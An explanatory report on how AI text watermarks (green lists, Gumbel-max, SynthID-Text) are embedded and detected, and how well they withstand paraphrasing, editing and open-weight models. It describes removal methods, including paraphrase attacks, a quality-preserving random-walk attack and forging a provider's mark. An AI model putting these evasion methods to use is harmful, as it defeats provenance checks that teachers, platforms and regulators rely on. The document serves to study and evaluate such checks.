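# Can text watermarks survive paraphrasing and open-weight models?

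## How a text watermark works and what it means to survive

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write by choosing one small piece of text after another. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in those choices. It adds no hidden characters or label, and the text looks like any other prose to a reader. A detector that holds a secret number, the key, can work out which choices the watermark favoured at each point and count how often the text matches them.

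Older methods altered finished text, for instance by swapping synonyms or inserting unusual characters, and often left visible traces. The current approach dates to late 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described a scheme built during his year's leave at OpenAI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now all mark some of their models' text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* links this to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. How useful the marks are depends on what happens to the text afterwards and on how much AI text was never marked.

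### How a model picks its words

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Separate software called the sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. All the designs below act on this last stage and don't change the model's weights, which are its internal parameters.

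Entropy measures how much freedom the sampler has in choosing the next token. It is high when several tokens have a real chance and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the difference with two sentences. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" are both good continuations, and the sampler uses a random number to choose between them. After a sentence saying that Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*, the only good continuation is "Mathematica".

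A watermark can be embedded only where the model has a choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) notes that people and machines produce the same words in low-entropy text, such as a well-known proverb or a standard line of code. Those words therefore don't show who wrote them, and forcing a different word would damage the text. This makes essays well suited to watermarking, unlike code, lists of prime numbers and short factual answers. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) adds that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice of tokens further. As models improve, there may therefore be less room for a watermark.

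The sampler feeds the key and the last few tokens of the text into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same inputs. The detector can read those tokens from the text, so with the key it can recompute the numbers the sampler used without the model or the user's prompt.

The number of preceding tokens to feed in is a compromise. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use one in their basic version, Google's scheme uses four, and Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the OpenAI prototype used five. With a very short window, the scheme keeps favouring the same tokens, and the text starts to overuse certain words. With a very long one, changing a single word changes the numbers for everything that follows within the window. Aaronson's rule of thumb was to guess how many words an editor might leave between changes, then make the window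 as long as possible while keeping it shorter than that gap.

### Green lists

The green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the easiest design to follow. Before each token, the software feeds the previous token and the key into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green part and a red part. In the "hard" version, the sampler then draws only from the green part. A person who doesn't know the lists will pick green tokens about half the time, while the watermarked model picks them every time, so a dozen or so words are enough to tell them apart. This restriction makes the prose worse, because the model cannot write "Barack Obama" if "Obama" happens to be red after "Barack".

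The practical version, called "soft", adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If green and red candidates were equally likely before, the sampler now picks green about 88% of the time. If one token was already nearly certain, the bonus has little effect.

To detect the mark, the software rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. If a text has $T$ scored tokens, $G$ of them green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

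$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary green, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the surplus of 30 is about 4.2 standard deviations, which is the z-score. Text written without the key would score that high roughly once in 100,000 times. Nobody could spot the pattern by reading, since 70 of the 200 tokens are still red.

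Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small 1.3-billion-parameter model. They flagged a text when z exceeded 4, which requires 129 green tokens and should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. The watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector flagged 98.4% of them. The passages it missed were mostly low-entropy, often text the model had memorised. It missed none of the three-quarters of passages with the most entropy.

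### Gumbel-max sampling

The green-list scheme creates its signal by changing the model's probabilities. Aaronson's scheme, usually called Gumbel-max after a standard sampling trick, keeps the probabilities and changes the source of randomness used to sample from them. The sampler uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a pseudorandom number $r$ between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest value of $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token.

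Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and gets $r$ = 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and gets $r$ = 0.8. The values come to about 0.31 and 0.57, so "grey" is chosen. An odd word with a probability of 0.01 would need an $r$ above 0.99 to be chosen instead, so unlikely words are still rarely picked.

The rule reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and the proof is short. If $r$ is uniformly random, the chance that $r^{1/p}$ falls below some value $x$ is $x^p$. A token wins when all its rivals fall below its own value, and the rivals' probabilities add up to $1-p$. The token's chance of winning is therefore

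$$\int_0^1 p\,x^{p-1}\,x^{1-p}\,dx = p$$

Someone without the key sees ordinary sampling. Someone with the key sees that the winning tokens have suspiciously high values of $r$.

The detection score adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ over all the tokens in the text. *TextSeal*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Sander, Chang and colleagues, sets out the statistics. In text written without the key, each term averages 1, so 200 tokens should total about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. If every step in watermarked text is an even choice between two words, the average term rises to 1.5 and the total to about 300, some seven standard deviations above what is expected without the key. If only one step in ten offers such a choice, the total is about 210, which is well within chance variation.

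That steep fall holds generally. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, so with a tenth of the entropy, it needs a hundred times as much text. The required length grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls, so cutting errors from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand doubles it.

With Gumbel-max, the same key and prompt always produce the same "random" numbers, so the model gives the same answer every time. If a run of tokens recurs within an answer, the sampler repeats its earlier choice and can get stuck in a loop. To reduce this repetition, Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, which weakens the mark, and TextSeal switches randomly between two keys.

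### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe, handles the sameness differently. At every step, it draws candidate tokens truly at random, then uses the key to choose among them.

In the paper's small example, the sampler draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, and the same token may be drawn more than once. The key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each token in each of three rounds. The software pairs the eight candidates at random, and the token with the higher first-round score in each pair advances, with ties broken by a coin toss. The four winners are paired again using the second-round scores, and the last two are compared using the third. The winner becomes the next token. When one token has 99% of the probability, it makes up nearly all the candidates and almost always wins regardless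 of its scores, so the watermark is weaker where the model has little choice.

Detection averages the 0s and 1s, which the paper calls g-values, over all tokens and all rounds. Text written without the key should average 0.5, and marked text a little more. If two words are equally likely, a single round raises the winner's expected score from 0.5 to 0.625. Each further round adds evidence but also uses up some of the remaining entropy, so later rounds add less. The paper generally uses 30 rounds. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on Blopig, the blog of an Oxford protein informatics group, gives the standard deviation of the average as $\sqrt{1/(4mn)}$ for $m$ rounds and $n$ tokens. With 30 rounds and 200 tokens that is about 0.0065, so an average of 0.53 would be more than 4.5 standard deviations above chance.

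### What "distortion-free" means

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) sorts the published schemes by whether they change the model's probabilities or only the randomness used to draw from them. The soft green list changes the probabilities, while Gumbel-max changes only the randomness. SynthID-Text can do either. With two competitors per match, it preserves the model's probabilities, and with more than two, it distorts them to make the mark stronger. Google uses the two-competitor form in Gemini. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and says this changes only the source of randomness.

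The guarantee behind "preserves" is an average over all the keys that a provider might have chosen. A provider that sticks to one key has a fixed set of favoured next words after any given few words. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tournament sampling as introducing "a variable logit bias", and a statistical test designed for green lists detected SynthID-Text on an open Google model. A single answer still reads as it would have without the mark, but many answers to the same prompt become more alike.

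### Reading a detector's result

Every detector needs a threshold, which determines two rates. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked texts that it correctly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In the 200-token green-list example, accepting a false positive rate of 1% would lower the threshold from 129 green tokens to 117. The detector would then catch more marked texts, but it would also wrongly flag about 1,000 in every 100,000 human essays, compared with 3 at the stricter threshold. The false positive rate is probably the most important number for a teacher or an editor, because each false positive could lead to an accusation.

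Length matters about as much. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the worked example, a 50-token text has a z of 2.1, which about one in sixty unwatermarked texts would reach by chance. At 800 tokens z is 8.5, too high for chance to be a serious explanation. The score z grows with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long has twice the z.

A detection rate therefore means little without a false positive rate and a text length. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false positive target. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached 98.4% at the same length and a far stricter threshold, but they used a much smaller model and a scheme that deliberately distorts the model's probabilities, so the two results don't show which design is better.

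The theoretical false positive rates also depend on each token having an independent chance of being green, which isn't the case in repetitive text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name forty times gains forty green tokens from one chance result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence once. According to the Blopig post, a provider's rate most needs checking against real documents for tables, citation lists and boilerplate methods sections.

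A correct flag shows only that the marked model chose many of the words. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. If they ask Claude only to fix the commas, there may be too few changes for the detector to register. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

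The flag means even that much only if the key stays secret. Aaronson discussed publishing the key so that anyone could check a text, but saw two problems. An attacker could keep adjusting a text until the detector no longer flagged it. A rival could also forge the watermark, producing text that carries a provider's mark although the provider's model didn't write it.

### How this differs from an "AI detector"

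Most of the tools that schools and publishers call AI detectors are classifiers, which judge style and use no key. Anthropic gives Pangram as an example and mentions some habits it can detect, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". The great advantage of a classifier is that it can be run on text from any model, including models whose makers never agreed to watermark their output.

A classifier's errors are harder to control. Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers perform inconsistently, do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Classifiers also depend on machine prose differing from human prose, and that difference may shrink as models improve, so developers must keep retraining them. A watermark's false positive rate comes from the arithmetic of the key and does not depend on how anyone writes. But each key detects only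 one provider's watermark. If Anthropic's detector finds no watermark, the text could still have come from an older Claude model without one, another company's model, or a person.

Providers could also store everything their models write and search the archive. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but worried that answering such queries could expose what other users had written.

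### Three meanings of "survive"

People who argue about whether watermarks survive often mean different things by "survive". The SynthID-Text paper touches on three of these meanings in its discussion of limitations, and a watermark can survive in one sense and fail in another.

In one sense, a watermark survives if it is still detectable after someone has edited the text. This is a matter of degree. In the worked example, if an editor replaces half of the 200 tokens and the surplus of green tokens falls from 30 to 15, z drops to 2.1, which is too low for confident detection. The mark is weaker but still present, and an 800-token text edited just as heavily would have a z of 4.2. Real edits do somewhat more damage, because changing a word also affects how the next few tokens are scored. Even so, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if an attacker who knew the lists changed 200 tokens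 of a 1,000-token hard-marked text, each in the most damaging way, z would still be 6.3.

Survival can also mean that the mark persists when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters. All the schemes above are sampling watermarks, added by the software that picks each token. People who run a model on their own machine control that software and can leave out the marking step. To keep the mark there, a developer would need a weight watermark, one built into the parameters so that ordinary sampling produces it. Aaronson told AXRP in 2023 that they did not know how to do that. A weight watermark would also have to withstand changes to the weights, since anyone who downloads a model can alter them.

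The last meaning of survival concerns the whole supply of AI text. Even a watermark that withstands every edit may be of little use if most AI text never had one. This kind of survival depends on the marked share, the fraction of all AI-written text that carries some provider's watermark when a model generates it. Dathathri and colleagues write that watermarking needs coordination between the companies that run these models, and that text from companies that don't take part calls for other methods, such as classifiers. Watermarking can also lower the marked share if it leads users to switch to models that don't watermark their text, an effect called displacement.

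### Three kinds of user

How much each of these matters depends on who is using the model. Many people paste the output unchanged. Aaronson remarked in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort". How well a watermark works against them depends mainly on the text's length and entropy, so it works very well for a long essay but poorly for a two-line answer or a page of code. According to the Blopig post, a university would catch mainly this group, with almost no false accusations.

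Other people choose a model that doesn't watermark its output. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, argued that watermarking was pointless because a determined cheat could pick from several capable models without watermarks. The choice has narrowed now that three of the largest providers watermark some of their output, but anyone with a good enough computer can still run an open-weight model. A better detector can't catch these users, because their text has no watermark to find.

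The hardest case to judge is a paraphrase attack, in which a user rewords marked text. Aaronson conceded in the 2022 lecture that the scheme would withstand a few inserted or deleted words but would not catch text that another AI had paraphrased. Anthropic likewise expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it, and adds that whether the rewritten text still counts as AI-generated is debatable. That argument is persuasive when someone rewrites an essay by hand, since the words are then their own, but it is much weaker when a second model does the rewriting, because the text is still machine-generated.

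The machine-learning researcher Raschka points out that an editor who cannot see which words carry the signal has to change many words to remove it, and may make the text worse. If a second model paraphrases the text and its provider also uses a watermark, the paraphrase carries that provider's watermark instead of the original, and a checker with both detectors would still find it. Machine paraphrasing therefore avoids detection only when the second model has no watermark or nobody checks for that model's watermark, so how well a watermark survives paraphrasing depends in part on how many other models are watermarked.

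## What proofs say about removing a watermark

Rewording usually weakens a watermark without removing it, because the replacement words are green only as often as chance allows. The green-list formula gives the amount of text a checker needs after rewording, and much of the theory on removal depends on the same relation between signal strength and text length.

### Dilution

Write $g = G/T$ for the share of green tokens. The z-score then becomes

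$$z = \frac{(g-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With half the vocabulary green, this simplifies to $2(g-\tfrac12)\sqrt{T}$. The 200-token example that was 65% green scored about 4.2. If rewording leaves it 55% green, the score drops to 0.1 × √200, or about 1.4, which about one in thirteen unmarked texts would reach by chance. Because the score grows with the square root of the length, getting back to 4.2 at 55% green takes nine times as many tokens, or 1,800 (around 1,300 English words).

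The text length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the surplus over chance, so when the surplus fell to a third of its earlier value, the length rose ninefold. In Aaronson's result, the length likewise grows with the inverse square of the entropy.

The amount of editing needed to remove two-thirds of the surplus depends on the scheme's window, because changing a token also disturbs the scores of the tokens just after it. The simplest case is an editor who changes tokens at random. With a window of one, a token keeps its score only if it and the token before it are both unchanged, so changing about 42% of the tokens removes two-thirds of the surplus. With a window of four, as in SynthID-Text, five tokens in a row must be unchanged, so changing about 20% is enough. Real editors tend to change words in clusters and leave whole sentences alone, which preserves more of the watermark.

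The z-score relies on a bell-curve approximation. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) proves a guarantee without that approximation for a related scheme that recolours the vocabulary independently at every step. The detector scores each green token +1 and each red one −1, then takes the average. An unmarked text of $N$ tokens, whatever its style, has at most a chance δ of averaging above $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/N}$. For a 1% false positive rate, that threshold is about 0.21 at 200 tokens. A text of that length that is 65% green averages 0.3 and is detected, while one that is 55% green averages 0.1 and would need about 920 tokens.

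A checker with enough text can detect any surplus that remains. Theorists disagree about whether a rewriter can remove all of the surplus without spoiling the text, and whether a checker can ever collect enough text.

### The distance between human and machine text

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to every detector, with or without a key. The limit depends on the total variation between human and model writing. For any set of possible essays, there is a probability that a person's essay is in the set and a probability that the model's essay is. Total variation is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if people and the model write every essay with the same probability, and 1 if no essay could come from both.

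Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a plain derivation of what this means for detection. Suppose a detector knows both lists perfectly and that human and machine essays are equally common. Its best rule is to name whichever source was more likely to produce the essay, and it errs whenever the less likely source wrote it. Adding up those errors gives an average error rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

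where TV is the total variation. No better algorithm can go lower, because the remaining errors come from essays that either source could have written.

Sadasivan and colleagues express the limit through the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Whatever texts a detector flags form one group, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging that cap over all false positive rates gives

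$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a total variation of 0.2, even the best detector scores below 0.7. To catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, a detector needs a total variation of at least 0.89.

The theorem is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premise that better models write more like people, so that the distance shrinks. Sadasivan and colleagues call this hard to establish, since nobody can list the probabilities of all essays. In one of their two experiments, larger neural networks matched an artificial three-token language more closely. In the other, they sorted the vocabulary into five broad groups and found that larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, came closer to human web text. Both results are consistent with the premise, but neither experiment used anything close to a full essay from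 a current model.

The premise fails from the start for watermarked text, because a watermark is meant to move the model's output away from human writing in a way that the key reveals. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that for a watermarked model the limit can be close to one. In the worked example, the distributions of green counts in 200-token texts at green rates of 65% and 50% have a total variation distance of about 0.97, so a detector that uses only the count can reach an average error of 1.5%. After rewording lowers the green rate from 65% to 55%, the distance falls to about 0.52 and the lowest possible error from the count rises to about 24%.

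Kirchenbauer and colleagues made a related point in a later paper. A computer's "random" choices come from a formula with a starting number, so a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write one of them. The total variation between model and human text is then almost 1, so the limit doesn't rule out any detector. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector can exploit this without the starting number, and that an evader could randomise it. The first objection applies to detectors without a key, but a provider's watermark detector has one. The second applies to people running an open-weight model, who control its sampler, but not to customers of a hosted model.

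The argument is stronger when applied to the paraphraser instead of the original model. Suppose a model paraphrases a marked passage and people write their own versions of the same content. Sadasivan and colleagues show that, for any watermark, the detector's flag rate on the model's versions is at most its flag rate on the human versions plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the paraphraser writes like a person, the detector must therefore either miss most of the paraphrases or flag many of the human versions too.

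What the result means depends largely on which humans the paraphraser is compared with. If they write the same content from scratch, flagging their text is a false positive. But a paraphraser that resembles them must have dropped the original phrasing, which a weak paraphraser fails to do. If they reword the marked passage itself, they will probably keep some of its phrases, so flagging their versions isn't clearly an error. The result therefore shows that a very good paraphraser removes the mark, but not how good any actual paraphraser is.

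### Whether more text restores detection

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit for a single text but point out that a checker often has many. Their example is a social media account with hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, the total variation between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. At a total variation of 0.1, the best AUROC from one sample is about 0.6, and it climbs towards 1 as samples accumulate. The number required is on the order of

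$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

where δ is the total variation for one sample and ε the target AUROC. This is the inverse square from the dilution calculation again. Nine reworded posts of 200 tokens, each 55% green, add up to the 1,800 tokens that bring z back to 4.2.

The most important assumption here is that the samples are independent. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document depend on each other and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays on the same assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the theorem to passages with dependent sentences, but the sample must then be larger, and the required size grows with the strength of the dependence. Their experiments used detectors that rely on style and no key, and the results fit the theory. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two independent samples instead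 of one. Paraphrasing lowered a stronger detector's performance by about 15%, though the detector still improved with longer text.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since one concerns how close the sources are and the other how much evidence there is. He cautions that although extra text can never hurt an ideal detector, the basic identity doesn't guarantee that the detector's error falls to zero. That requires assuming that human and machine text keep differing as the text gets longer.

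For a watermark, this assumption means that a surplus persists. The assumption is reasonable for an account that posts lightly edited output from one model, and a platform could pool those posts. It fails if the account mixes human-written posts with machine-written ones, or uses a paraphraser that leaves no surplus. It also doesn't help an examiner who has only a single page.

### Walking to an unmarked text

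*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes a more direct argument against watermarks, based on what an attacker can do with one marked answer. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark only has to withstand a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities, even without the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

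The attacker can judge whether a new answer to the prompt is at least as good as the old one, and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The attacker changes the watermarked answer slightly, keeps the change if the quality holds, discards it otherwise, and repeats.

The proof treats this as a random walk on a network. Each good answer to the prompt is a point, and a line joins two points if one small change turns one into the other. If a path exists between any two good answers and the walk doesn't cycle at fixed intervals, then after enough steps the chance of ending at any given answer depends only on the shape of the network, not on where the walk started. The network doesn't depend on the key, so the final answer is as unrelated to the key as a text written without the provider's model, and the detector flags it no more often than its false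 positive rate.

Under the formal theorem, the attacker's success rate is about half of one minus the false positive rate, or 45% when the false positive rate is 10%. The factor of one half arises because Zhang and colleagues assume the network is well connected only for answers of at least median quality, and a marked answer may start below that. If the network is also well connected further down the quality scale, the success rate approaches the maximum of 90%. The number of changes the attacker must try is proportional to the mixing time divided by the chance that a change keeps the quality. The mixing time is the number of steps until the walk's position barely depends on where it started.

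The result depends mostly on the mixing time, and the theorem doesn't establish how long that is for real prose. Changing a story's main character from a sailor to a farmer, for example, means changing many sentences together, and every halfway version is incoherent. A walk that must preserve quality at each step may therefore never get from one story to the other. Zhang and colleagues discuss prompts with only one good answer, where the walk can't move, and reply that such answers have no room for a watermark either. Their reply settles that extreme case but not the ordinary one, in which good answers form clusters that small changes can't easily link.

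In practice, though, an attacker only has to push the detection score below the threshold, which happens long before the walk has completely forgotten the starting text. A slow walk is therefore a bigger problem for the proof than for the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the attack on three published schemes with a 7-billion-parameter open model, mostly on news passages of about 200 tokens. They made the small changes with a model much weaker than the one that wrote the text. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant that keeps one green list throughout, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free scheme.

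GPT-4, judging on a scale from −1 to 1, preferred the original only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09. Those scores cover only successful attacks, so they may make the attack look better than it is. The researchers ran the walk until the average detection score fell below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. A detector using that threshold would still have caught some of the texts, but one using the stricter 1% threshold of 2.3 would have caught fewer. Quality checking mattered a great deal, since the judge preferred the watermarked text in all 40 comparisons when the weaker model wrote passages unaided.

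The other assumption, that the attacker can judge quality, rests on the idea that checking an answer is no harder than producing it. This is plausible for a school essay but doubtful for a specialised legal opinion, if the attacker wants the text because they can't assess such an opinion themselves. A model can do the judging, however, and Zhang and colleagues expect this assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Today's models are far stronger than those of 2023, which favours the attacker, but an attacker with a strong unmarked model has less need for the marked one.

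The attacker in the theorem also has more freedom than a paraphraser, because the final text must answer the prompt as well as the original did but needn't mean the same thing. That is enough for a student who wants any passing essay, but someone trying to disguise a particular report could end up with a different one. The proof therefore rules out watermarks that survive every quality-preserving change, but not ones that survive limited editing or even rewording that keeps the meaning.

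### Marks that no outsider can notice

Cryptographers have built watermarks with guarantees about both text quality and resistance to edits. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir introduced the quality guarantee, undetectability, in 2023. It means that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, however many queries it makes.

This is much stronger than "distortion-free" in the usual sense, which covers one answer at a time. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model outputs random strings of bits, and its watermarked version picks one random string as the key and returns it every time. Any single answer has exactly the same distribution as one from the original model, so the scheme is distortion-free, but asking a second question reveals the watermark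 because the answer is the same.

The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir resembles the window-based designs of Aaronson and of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Its window extends until the preceding tokens contain enough entropy that the same window is very unlikely to recur. Christ and Gunn (2024) explain in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that this hides the mark but makes it fragile, because detection needs many long stretches of unaltered text. In a simplified setting where each token is one bit and the window has $\ell$ bits, the mark tolerates an error rate well below $1/\ell$, and repeated windows start to reveal it after about $2^{\ell/2}$ samples. With a 20-bit window, repeats appear after about a thousand samples, and the tolerable error rate is well under 5%. A 100-bit window hides the mark for about $10^{15}$ samples, but the tolerable error rate falls well below 1%.

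Christ and Gunn avoid this trade-off with a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover the message from a damaged copy. A pseudorandom code also adds structure, but without the key its codewords look like random coin flips. The sampler uses a fresh codeword in place of its random numbers, so each bit of the text tends to agree with the matching bit of the codeword, and the detector can treat the finished text as a damaged copy of some codeword.

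The key is a secret list of parity checks. Each check names a small set of positions whose bits should add up to an even number. In unrelated text, about half the checks come out even, and in marked text slightly more do. If a check covers $t$ positions and errors have flipped a fraction $p$ of the bits, the check comes out even with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1-2p)^t$$

With ten positions per check and 20% of bits flipped, each check still holds with probability 50.3%. A detector would need roughly half a million independent checks to reach a z-score of 4.2, so the tolerance for flipped bits applies only to very long texts. Smaller checks would strengthen the signal, but an outsider could then find them by trying every combination of positions.

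The mark provably survives if an editor flips each bit independently with any fixed probability below one half. If the scheme assigns each vocabulary token a random bit, replacing 60% of the tokens flips only about 30% of the bits, because a replacement token has the same bit half the time. The mark can also survive random deletion of any fixed fraction of the bits below 100%, but only in text with few repeated words. It survives cropping if the remaining text has enough entropy. These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, mainly learning parity with noise, are hard for computers. A reviewer showed that one assumption in an early version was false, and Christ and Gunn changed the parameters to avoid it.

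Golowich and Moitra criticise the deletion result because editors don't delete words independently at random, and because the proof treats a language model as if earlier words had little influence on later ones. In their own scheme, each token points to a position in the hidden codeword, so a missing or extra word doesn't shift the positions the decoder assigns to the others. The watermark survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them. That fraction doesn't shrink as the text grows, but it may be small. Their proof requires a very large vocabulary and text in which the average token has a fixed share of the maximum possible entropy, which suits free prose far better than code.

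They think a watermark should survive edits to a constant fraction of the text, because swapping 5% of words for synonyms takes little skill and honest editors change text at a steady rate. They aim the scheme at "honest" or "lazy" editors and don't expect it to stop a determined adversary, who could use an unmarked model.

More recent work offers more codes to choose from but has not closed the gap. Abdalla and Vershynin prove undetectability without assuming that any problem is computationally hard, but preserving the text's probabilities exactly requires a key as long as the text, and inserting or deleting a word breaks the alignment between the two. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) removes the need for a very large vocabulary by building codes for insertions, deletions and substitutions over a small, fixed set of symbols. Its introduction still describes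 the theory for such edits as "far from satisfactory".

### Why a paraphrase falls outside these guarantees

All these results measure damage by counting changes to the original sequence of tokens. A paraphrase that barely changes the meaning can count as a nearly total change. Turning "The weather today was cold and overcast" into "It was a grey, chilly day" takes seven word edits, as many as the first sentence has words. Moving a paragraph counts as deleting all of it and inserting it again elsewhere. If a second model makes a new choice for almost every word, about half the bits no longer match the codeword, and the Christ and Gunn guarantee stops at an error rate of one half.

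Errors in a paraphrase also aren't independent. The rewriter keeps names, quotations and technical terms, where the mark was weak because the original model had little choice, and changes the flexible wording that carried most of the signal. This can happen even if the rewriter isn't trying to remove the mark, since it has to keep the fixed terms to preserve the meaning. It fits the published tests that Nemecek and colleagues review, in which paraphrase and translation reduce detection far more than light editing does.

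One possible defense is to put the code into the meaning of a text instead of its words. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that any robust undetectable watermark must contain something like a pseudorandom code. It also notes that if the code is in a semantic representation, general edits to the content become substitutions, which the codes handle well. This suits images, whose internal representation has a fixed size, but language models generally need codes that also handle insertions and deletions. Even a watermark in the meaning would still be vulnerable to the random walk of Zhang and colleagues, because their attack can end at an essay with a different meaning.

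## Laboratory tests of paraphrasing, translation and editing

The proofs don't establish how much of a watermark an ordinary rewriter removes. Researchers measure this by generating watermarked passages, altering them and running the detector again. Published results range from nearly full detection to none. Much of this variation comes from the length of the passages, the false positive rate, how heavily the rewriter changed the text, and whether the researchers checked that the altered text was still of good quality.

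### Two studies from 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that paraphrases whole paragraphs. Users can control how much the vocabulary changes and how much the content is reordered. DIPPER's rewrites evaded several detectors, including a watermark detector. Paraphrasing reduced the share of machine texts caught by DetectGPT, a detector that uses no key, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a 1% false positive rate. As a defence, the researchers proposed searching an archive like the one Aaronson considered for text with the same meaning. This caught 80% to 97% of the paraphrases at the same false positive rate.

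Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues reported a more hopeful result that year in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They had people and models paraphrase text carrying a green-list watermark. After strong paraphrasing by people, the watermark was still detectable from about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The researchers attributed this to paraphrasers keeping short runs of the original wording, which preserve some of the surplus of green tokens.

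The 800-token length matters a great deal because, in the dilution formula, the score grows with the square root of the length. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a z-score of about 4.3. With half the vocabulary green, an 800-token text that just reaches this score is about 57.5% green. A 200-token extract from it would score about 2.1, which is too low even for a 1% false positive rate. The same paraphrasing could therefore leave a watermark detectable in a long test but not in a short one.

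### Swapping words

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tested SynthID-Text against four kinds of alteration. They had a 1.3-billion-parameter model continue web pages, and compared 200 watermarked passages with 200 human-written ones, all 200 tokens long. For each attack, they chose the detection threshold that gave the best F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are watermarked. The false positive rate therefore differs between attacks.

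Their mildest attack replaced words with synonyms. At a nominal replacement rate of 30%, the detector caught 98% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of human-written ones. At 70%, it caught 82% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

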